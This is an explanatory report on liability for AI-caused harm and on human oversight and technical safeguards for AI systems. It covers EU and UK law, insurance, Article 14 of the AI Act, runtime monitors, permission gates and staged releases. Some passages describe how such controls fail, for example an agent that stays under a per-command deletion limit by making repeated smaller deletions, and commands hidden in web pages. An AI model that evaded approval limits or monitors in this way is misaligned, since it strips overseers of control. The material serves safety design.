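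An update that changes a product so much that the law treats it as new is called a *substantial modification*. Where no other safety rule defines the term, the change must alter the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee, and must also add or increase a hazard. Whoever makes such a change outside the manufacturer's control, and then sells the product or puts it into service, becomes liable as a manufacturer. A factory that retrains a purchased controller for a different process could take on this liability without realising it.

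A company can still avoid liability by showing that the defect resulted from obeying the law or, if it made only a component, that the fault lay in the design of the larger product. The defence that will cause the most argument over AI applies when scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. Courts must judge this by the most advanced knowledge available to anyone, not by what the company knew. A carmaker could hardly claim that nobody knew about distribution shift, but it might argue that finding one rare error would have taken a billion test miles. Courts will have to decide whether a defect that is impractical to find counts as undiscoverable. Member states may abolish this defence for particular kinds of product.

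### An injured worker under both sets of rules

Suppose a factory buys a controller whose AI model regulates the steam supply to a tank. A year later, the manufacturer sends a retrained model over the internet. The new model misreads an unusual pattern of sensor signals and opens the steam valve while a worker is cleaning the tank. Her burns cost her €400,000 in care and lost earnings. Her rights depend on when the manufacturer placed the controller on the market.

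| Question | November 2026 | January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Is the downloaded model a product? | Unclear | Yes |
| Can she obtain the logs and test results? | Only if national law allows it | Yes, if her claim is plausible |
| What if the manufacturer withholds them? | National law decides | The court presumes a defect |
| What if the model is too complex for her to prove the defect? | Her claim may fail | She has to show only that a defect is likely |
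| Can the manufacturer reply that the fault arose after the sale? | Yes | No, because it supplied the update |

The older controller could still come under the new rules if the retrained model counted as a substantial modification. Otherwise, two workers with the same injury from the same update could have very different chances of compensation.

Suppose the factory had also disabled an interlock that would have kept the valve shut. The manufacturer would still owe the worker the full €400,000, because a third party's mistake does not reduce its liability. It could then try to recover part of the money from the factory under national law. The worker's own carelessness, however, could reduce the award.

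Under the European rules, a carmaker whose defective car hit a bystander would owe all of the compensation, even if the driver was mostly at fault, whereas Tesla owed only its 33 percent share in the Florida case. But the directive provides only for compensation, so the bystander could not claim punitive damages under it.

The directive also covers only injury and damage to private property or private data, so discrimination or purely financial loss alone is not enough for a claim. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make fault-based claims easier to prove, including those against organisations that use AI carelessly. It withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. A patient who says a hospital used a sound tool badly therefore still depends on national negligence law.

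### When a company answers for the driving

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a car qualifies as self-driving only if the government has authorised it to drive itself safely and legally. A company, the "authorised self-driving entity", is then responsible for how it drives. The person in the driving seat becomes a "user-in-charge", who cannot be prosecuted for offences, such as speeding, that arise from how the car drives itself.

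That protection ends if the car signals the person to take over and the handover period runs out. The user-in-charge also keeps duties unrelated to steering, such as insuring the car. A licensed operator must oversee the journeys of vehicles that don't need anyone on board to take over.

The government has to set safety principles aimed at making authorised cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, which is a higher standard than the human average. Regulators can fine a company or suspend its authorisation, and misleading them about safety is a crime.

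An earlier law, from 2018, governs compensation. If an insured automated car causes a crash while driving itself, its insurer pays the victim first and can then claim against the manufacturer or anyone else at fault. The victim does not have to work out which component failed.

The Act became law in May 2024, but most of it needs further regulations before it takes effect. In June 2025, the government said it aimed to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027 and to allow small pilots of driverless taxis and buses from spring 2026. The Act does not protect the driver of a Level 2 car, who is still responsible for everything the car does.

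### How contracts and insurance move the loss

When the controller burned the worker, it also damaged equipment and stopped production, costing the factory €2 million. The directive does not cover these losses, because it compensates only people and excludes property used exclusively for business. The factory has to rely on its contract with the manufacturer. If that contract limits liability to one year's fees of €60,000, the factory bears the other €1.94 million.

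A limit like this cannot reduce what the manufacturer owes the worker, but it can determine which company finally bears the cost. The manufacturer might have bought the faulty model from a small software firm and agreed not to seek reimbursement from that firm. The directive expressly allows such agreements, to help small firms innovate. The worker can still claim from either company, but if the manufacturer pays her, it cannot recover the money from the software firm.

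Large suppliers can similarly use their bargaining power to shift risk to customers. A hospital that wants a popular AI tool may have to accept terms that disclaim accuracy and make the hospital responsible for checking every output. The hospital then bears the risk of errors that its staff are poor at catching and that only the supplier can fix. Its best protection is to negotiate before signing, for example by requiring notice of updates, access to logs after an incident and a liability cap high enough to cover a serious failure.

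Insurance would normally cover much of the remaining loss, but some insurers have begun to exclude AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording used by many US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. These exclusions probably would not affect the steam controller, because its model does not generate text or images. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader exclusion for professional and management liability policies, covering almost any use of AI. An engineering firm whose policy had that exclusion could be uninsured for an error that began in an AI draft, while the engineer who sealed the plans would remain fully liable.

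Besides the usual uncertainty about a new technology, AI poses a problem for insurers because copies of a model fail together. This can break the assumption that losses are independent, which makes insurance affordable. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 factories, each with a 1 percent chance per year of a €2 million loss. It expects about ten claims a year, or €20 million, and if the losses are independent it will seldom see more than 20. If all the factories run the same model and one bad update can strike them all, the average cost may still be €20 million a year, but a single bad year could cost €2 billion.

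### Does stricter liability make products safer?

Liability should encourage safety by charging the company that can change the design. Suppose fitting driver-monitoring cameras to 100,000 cars would cost $100 per car and prevent five deaths, which courts would value at $10 million each. The cameras would cost $10 million and prevent $50 million of harm. If the carmaker expected to pay a third of the damages for every death, it would owe about $17 million without the cameras, so fitting them would save it money. If only half of the families won their cases, it would owe about $8 million, and leaving the cameras out would be cheaper.

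Many families might never win, because they cannot show that the automation was on or what it detected. Better crash records and the new European presumptions would bring what carmakers pay closer to the harm they cause. Economists sometimes argue that punitive damages also do this, since a large award in one case can make up for cases that never reach court. Electrek argues that capping the Tesla award would badly weaken the pressure on carmakers. But a jury has no good way to know how many cases a company has escaped, so it could easily set the award too high.

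Business groups think the verdict will make cars less safe. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed with three other trade associations, argues that the jury punished Tesla for offering one safety technology without adding others, and that manufacturers might respond by offering none. It also says that braking for objects outside the lane could cause more false alarms and rear-end crashes. One of the three associations represents insurers, who have an interest in smaller awards.

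The Chamber's argument depends on the technology improving safety. It is persuasive for automatic emergency braking, which reduces crashes, but much less so for partial automation, since the IIHS found no lower crash rate in cars that had it. If liability led carmakers to restrict partial automation to suitable roads, or to delay it until they could monitor drivers properly, the public might lose some convenience but little safety.

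Driverless taxis make a better case for the Chamber's side. Waymo reports that its cars have far fewer serious crashes than human drivers would. Courts can make a company like Waymo pay for the crashes its cars cause, but it isn't paid for preventing others. It might therefore expand too slowly, and more people would die in crashes caused by human drivers. Damages limited to the actual harm are less likely to cause this delay than punitive awards of unpredictable size.

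Evidence from other industries suggests that the amount of liability affects how much companies innovate. In Viscusi and Moore's 1993 study of US manufacturers, companies with higher liability costs did more research on their products, except at very high costs, where the relationship reversed. The study predates modern AI and measured innovation, not injuries, so it cannot show whether $243 million is too much for a crash like the one in Key Largo.

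In the United States, lawmakers may settle the question before researchers do. A Florida bill would have limited the liability of companies that make driver-assistance systems and allowed punitive damages only in narrow circumstances. It died in committee in March 2026, but its sponsor can file it again. The European Commission must evaluate the new directive by December 2030, including its costs and benefits and whether companies can still buy product liability insurance.

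## What makes oversight effective, and what can replace it?

Liability makes a company pay after an accident. To prevent accidents, the European Union's AI Act also requires that people be able to supervise the AI systems it classes as high-risk. People often supervise poorly, so engineers also build safeguards that do not depend on anyone's attention.

### What Article 14 requires

The rule is Article 14 of the Act. According to the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must supply a high-risk system in a form that enables its human supervisors to:

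- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system so that it halts "in a safe state".

Oversight must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The provider can build the oversight measures into the product or specify them for the organisation that uses it.

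Article 14 sets no minimum standard for how well human oversight must work. A supplier could give radiologists a manual, a confidence score and an off switch without anyone measuring how many of the bleeds missed by the tool they catch. The second ability, awareness of automation bias, offers the least protection. Parasuraman and Manzey found that training and instructions did not prevent the bias, so a radiologist who knows about it can still follow the tool.

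These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, moved the start date for stand-alone systems, including those in critical infrastructure, from August 2026 to December 2, 2027. For AI inside products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, the duties start on August 2, 2028, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

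### Can a weak check do harm?

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveyed 41 policies and found that they assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, although the evidence suggests otherwise. Green argues that such policies can legitimise flawed systems, because officials can point to the person overseeing the algorithm instead of fixing it. Green proposes shifting the burden of proof to agencies, which would have to show by experiment that their form of oversight works before deploying a system.

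One reply is that a fallible check can still reduce harm, and Green concedes that staff have sometimes overridden many of an algorithm's errors. Whether this reply succeeds depends on what would happen without the check.

Suppose a hospital sees 1,000 patients a year with brain bleeds, and its radiologists miss 40 of them when they read every scan themselves. An AI tool working alone would miss 100. Radiologists who review the tool's results catch half of its misses, so the hospital now misses 50. The check catches 50 bleeds that the tool alone would miss, but the hospital misses ten more than before it bought the tool. If the managers bought the tool only because a radiologist would check its results, Green is right that the check did harm. If the hospital has too few radiologists to read every scan and would otherwise use the tool alone, the check is well worth keeping.

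An experiment could measure all three miss rates, but it would have to be large. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference between missing 4 and 5 percent of bleeds, researchers would need about 6,700 patients with bleeds in each group. They could gather enough cases faster by using old scans with known diagnoses, but radiologists may concentrate harder when they know they are in a study.

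Green wrote about government decisions, many of which depend on judgements about a person's circumstances. Engineering questions, such as whether a weld is cracked, more often have a right answer to check decisions against. Green's proposal may therefore be easier to follow in a factory than in a benefits office.

### Three layers and three standards

Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into layers, because a person who checks single outputs cannot see every kind of fault. *Real-time* oversight means correcting or stopping an output before it does harm, as when a radiologist changes the tool's report on one patient. *Systemic* oversight means looking for patterns across many cases and changing the model or how staff use it. A clinical safety officer might notice that missed bleeds are becoming more common, and a hospital committee might then restrict the tool to certain patients. *Compliance*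 oversight enforces laws and contracts, for instance by requiring the model to be retrained.

Waymo's engineers found the cause of its school-bus fault through systemic oversight, by analysing events across the fleet, but only after cars had driven past stopped buses. The slower layers of oversight can stop a fault from recurring, but engineers usually need some failures to analyse first.

Gaube and colleagues also set out three increasingly demanding standards for effective oversight.

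| Standard | What the person must do | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Handover | Take over when the AI fails or reaches its limits | A driver gets no warning and is looking at a phone |
| Error detection | Notice wrong outputs and decide whether to override them | A radiologist sees an unmarked scan and stops looking |
| Synergy | Correct wrong outputs and leave right ones alone, ideally until the pair does better than either alone | An inspector rejects more good welds than the bad ones they catch |

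An inspector who catches most of a model's errors can still fail the third standard. Rules that require only that a person can override the system do not test for this.

The framework grew out of a research seminar in 2025. Gaube and colleagues tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. It helped them find unclear duties and missing support, but they did not measure whether using it made anyone safer.

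### One unsafe command

A *runtime monitor* is a separate, simpler mechanism that checks an AI component's outputs while the system is running and blocks unsafe ones. Engineers often pair it with a backup controller that follows fixed rules. The backup may waste energy, but engineers understand it well enough to rely on it.

Suppose an AI model controls the steam that heats a tank, and the pressure must never exceed 8 bar. With the steam valve fully open, the pressure rises by at most 0.05 bar per second. The monitor checks the pressure every second, and the valve takes 10 seconds to close. Before the monitor allows another second of full steam, it therefore needs a margin of 0.05 × (1 + 10) = 0.55 bar. An unsafe command might then go as follows:

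1. At 7.30 bar, the model misreads an unusual pattern of sensor signals and orders the valve fully open. The worst case is 7.85 bar (7.30 + 0.55), so the monitor lets the command through.
2. Three seconds later, the pressure has reached 7.45 bar. The worst case is now exactly 8 bar, so the monitor allows one more second.
3. At 7.50 bar, the worst case is 8.05 bar. The monitor blocks the command and switches control to the backup.
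4. The backup closes the valve. Even if steam kept flowing at the full rate for all 10 seconds, the pressure would peak at 8 bar. The backup then holds the tank at 6 bar until an engineer has examined the log.

The monitor stops the command without any information about why the model was wrong. It needs only a pressure reading, the fastest possible rise in pressure and the time the valve takes to close, but an error in any of these can make it fail. If the monitor shares a sensor with the model and that sensor sticks at 7 bar, the monitor will allow every command, so it should have its own sensor. If someone fits a larger steam pipe, the pressure may rise faster than the engineers assumed.

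The margin also prevents the model from using full steam above 7.45 bar, even when that would be safe and efficient. A faster valve that closed in 4 seconds would ease this limit by cutting the margin to 0.25 bar.

This kind of monitor works only if engineers can define "unsafe" by what they can measure. They can set a limit on pressure, but they can't define in measurable terms which camera images contain a pedestrian. A car's monitor can check something simpler, such as whether the radar detects any object within braking distance, but then it may brake for overpasses.

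### Google's cooling controller

From 2016, an AI system at Google recommended settings for cooling the company's data centres. Operators found that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort, so the developers let the next version send commands directly. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes how it worked. Every five minutes, the AI read thousands of sensors and predicted how possible settings would affect energy use. It discarded settings it was unsure about and checked its choice against limits set by the operators. The data centre's control system then checked the command against its own limits. If the AI broke a limit anyway, the system automatically switched to a neutral state, with conventional rules as a backup. Operators could also take over at any time.

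By Google's own figures, average energy savings were about 30 percent, up from 12 percent when direct control began. The company had kept the AI within a narrow range of settings, giving up some savings for safety. Gamble and Gao do not report how many commands the checks rejected, so it is hard to know how much safety the checks added.

The developers later adapted the method for two commercial sites, one on a university campus and one with shops, flats and a clinic. In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) alternated daily between the AI and the existing rule-based controller so that both faced similar weather. The cooling systems used about 9 percent less energy under the AI at one site and 13 percent less at the other.

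Luo and colleagues could guarantee limits on the AI's commands, such as the lowest water temperature it may request, but not on the results, such as the temperature the water reaches, because enforcing those limits depends on the AI's predictions. Several neural networks predict the result of each possible command. The system rejects a command if the average prediction, plus a margin for how much the networks disagree, breaks the limit. Suppose the water must stay below 7.5°C, the average prediction is 7.0°C with a standard deviation of 0.3°C, and the margin is two standard deviations. The total is 7.6°C, so the system rejects the command.

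This method detects uncertainty only when the networks disagree. Because they learn from the same records, they may all make the same wrong prediction in unfamiliar conditions. The margin is then small, and the command goes through. The building's own control system therefore runs separate safety checks and can change a command before it reaches the equipment.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) treats this work as two field experiments, not as proof of a broad and lasting rollout. Commercial use has grown since. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) describes growing use of AI to cool data centres, but warns that reported savings are not always comparable and may be a poor guide to what another site would save. Gao now runs Phaidra, which sells AI for data centres. In September 2026, Phaidra's *Maximize resilience and token throughput across your AI factory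 infrastructure* page announced a deployment at Aligned Data Centers that gives operators "AI-driven insights". This sounds closer to the 2016 advisory system than to direct control.

### Limits on use and safe ways to stop

Narrowing a system's operational design domain keeps it away from conditions it handles badly. Waymo did this when it kept its cars off faster roads where flooding was likely. The restriction reduces service, and it works only if something reliably detects when the system has reached the limit.

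Limits on the use of an AI model are easiest to enforce when people can tell without AI whether they apply. Suppose an inspection model misses many hairline cracks, and a new steel supplier's parts have more of them. The factory can use delivery notes to identify that supplier's parts and send them all to human inspectors until it has retested the model. A rule to use the model "only on parts without hairline cracks" would be useless, because finding the cracks is the model's job.

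A system that reaches its limits needs a safe state to go to. Closing the steam valve is safe for the tank in the example, but if a chemical reaction inside produced its own heat, the cooling would have to keep running. An insulin pump that stops protects the patient from an overdose, but within hours the patient may be dangerously short of insulin. It might be better for the pump to return to a fixed dose that a doctor chose beforehand.

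Stopping a car can itself be dangerous. A Level 2 car that halts in a motorway lane because its driver has not responded becomes a stationary obstacle, like those that two BlueCruise cars hit in 2024. A single command that stopped every robotaxi in a city could block ambulances and fire engines. Designers therefore have to choose a safe state for each situation, such as staying put after a collision but leaving the lane after a sensor fault. The car's software can also select the wrong state, as happened when a Cruise car tried to pull over with a woman trapped underneath.

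### Permission to act

For software agents, a separate program with fixed rules can form a similar barrier by controlling which of the model's proposed commands run. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend that this program refuse by default when it cannot determine where an instruction came from, which would block many commands hidden in web pages or emails. They also recommend that it record the evidence behind each action and the rule that permitted it.

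The barrier can fail to stop harm that builds up in small steps. Suppose a rule requires a person's approval to delete more than 1,000 records at once. An agent that deletes 900 records ten times removes 9,000 without approval, and it may not be trying to avoid the rule. Limits should therefore cover a whole task as well as each command. A tight limit also delays legitimate work until somebody approves it, and people who must approve too many requests stop reading them.

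Making actions reversible reduces the need for human approval. *Mission-Critical AI* (Sardana, 2026), an opinion piece by a software architect, lists reversibility among the practical ways to preserve human authority. If a database keeps deleted records for 30 days, a company can let an agent delete records without approval and use its reviewers' time for actions nobody can undo, such as sending money or opening a valve.

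### New versions in stages

In a *staged release*, a company installs a new version on a small part of its fleet first and keeps the old version ready so it can switch back.

Suppose 3,000 cars make 60,000 trips a day, a new version does something dangerous once in 10,000 trips, and engineers need 30 days to recognise the pattern and fix it. If every car gets the new version, there will be six dangerous events a day, or 180 before the fix. If only 30 cars get it, there will be about two before the fix.

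The small group also makes the fault harder to find. The 30 cars would have about a one-in-six chance of going 30 days without a dangerous event, and the company might then send the fault to the whole fleet. Staging therefore limits the damage from common faults but does little about rare ones. Returning to the old version also has risks, since it may contain a fault that the new one had fixed.

CISA and ASD's ACSC also recommend that plant owners try the AI on equipment built for testing, then on more realistic equipment outside production, before using it on the live plant. This suits a model that changes once or twice a year. Luo and colleagues retrained their cooling model every day, which left no time for a month of trials. A system retrained that often has to rely more on checks outside the model, because those stay the same whichever version is running.

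### Testing the supervisors

An organisation can test its supervisors by planting errors. A factory might take an X-ray of a weld it knows is bad, label it as passed by the model, and slip it into an inspector's normal work. Airports similarly use software to add images of weapons to X-rays of ordinary bags.

Without planted errors, a factory can take years to learn how many mistakes an inspector catches. An inspector who checks 200 welds a day may encounter a real error only about once every five days, and the factory may never learn about the errors the inspector misses. Planting one error a day gives the factory 100 results in 100 working days.

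Testing an inspector with only a few planted errors gives an imprecise estimate of how many they catch. If an inspector catches seven out of ten, their true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 35 to 93 percent (a 95 percent confidence interval). If they catch 70 out of 100, the range narrows to between 60 and 79 percent. Ten tests may be enough to identify an inspector who notices almost nothing, but they are too few to show that someone is good enough to protect a pressure vessel.

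Planted errors may also help inspectors stay alert. In this example, they would encounter errors six times as often and get quick feedback on each planted one. The benefit could disappear when the tests stop, so a good result from one week of testing is weak evidence of how well they will perform over the following year. Frequent errors may make inspectors too suspicious, so the factory should count how many good welds they reject.

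The main weakness of planted errors is that somebody has to choose them. If the planted welds have obvious cracks and the model's real mistakes involve faint ones, the score will be too high. Past mistakes by the same model make better tests, but a new model has none. Some jobs also do not allow realistic tests. Researchers cannot leave a stopped car on a motorway to see whether a driver using Level 2 automation notices, so they have to use simulators or test tracks.

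Planted errors could provide much of the evidence that Article 14 does not explicitly require. But Gaube and colleagues warn that compliance with oversight rules is hard to test, partly because the results depend on the organisation as well as the person. For example, an inspector who does well in a quiet week may do much worse when managers reward speed.

### Advice for industrial plants

The December 2025 guidance from CISA and its partners covers many of these measures for plants and infrastructure. It advises owners to consider whether an established technology would meet their needs before turning to AI. If they do use AI, it advises them to limit the AI's active control without a person "in the loop" and to set thresholds at which the plant returns to conventional automation or manual control. The agencies prefer designs that send data out of the plant's network for the AI to analyse,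 since a permanent connection into the plant could also let an attacker in.

The agencies say language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in such plants, because AI may be unreliable and can invent plausible but false information. Language models have improved greatly since then, but the advice still makes sense for an interlock. An interlock has to respond the same way every time, and a simple rule does that more cheaply.

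The agencies also want operators to know how often the AI raises false alarms compared with real ones. Suppose a model checks 100 generators every month and two of them fail each year. If 5 percent of its checks on healthy generators produce a false alarm, staff will get about 60 false alarms a year and at most two real ones. At least 29 of every 30 alarms would be false, even though the model sounds 95 percent accurate, and staff would soon learn to ignore them.

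The guidance is voluntary, and it does not report how much its measures reduce accidents. BP and several companies that sell security products contributed to it. The agencies advise limiting active control, not banning it, so their caution does not necessarily conflict with the ENEOS plant, where a model sets two valves without anyone approving each change. ENEOS has several of the safeguards they recommend, including fixed limits and an off switch.

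### When can the person stop watching?

Removing the human from real-time supervision is easiest to defend when that person prevents little harm and something else can provide the protection. At ENEOS's column, for example, someone watching the screen for a whole shift would probably add little, while the interlocks work at any hour. The same is true of the tank, provided that the monitor has its own sensor and a safe state to go to.

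Where no simple monitor exists, the case for removing human supervision has to rest on measured results. A pedestrian detector cannot have a complete rule-based check, but Waymo's record of injury crashes gives some reason to let its cars drive without a person watching each one. A developer with no such record should keep trained safety drivers and test whether they notice hazards. Green accepts that algorithms can appropriately make some decisions mainly by themselves. Here too, the company should have to prove that removing the supervisor does not increase harm. Showing that the supervisor performs poorly is not enough, because the system may be worse without one.

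By this standard, carmakers could not simply tell Level 2 drivers to stop watching. Drivers are unreliable at noticing stopped vehicles, but on a fast road at night a car like the Mach-E may have no other protection against hitting one. The carmaker would first have to make the car detect stopped vehicles and brake for them, or restrict where the system works. A hospital has less reason to remove the radiologist, who has time to read the scan before seeing the tool's answer. For software agents, the best candidates for running without human review are actions that are easy to reverse and whose effects cannot spread to other systems.

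Gaube and colleagues acknowledge that real-time supervision may be impossible for some groups of interacting agents, and suggest that these systems may need guardrails before deployment. If nobody can build adequate guardrails, not deploying the system would be safer than appointing a supervisor who cannot follow what it does.

Even without a real-time supervisor, someone still has to follow trends, investigate what the monitor blocks and have the authority to suspend the system. If the company plans to return to manual control when the system fails, it also has to keep paying people to practise it. Otherwise, the staff who take over may never have run the plant by hand.
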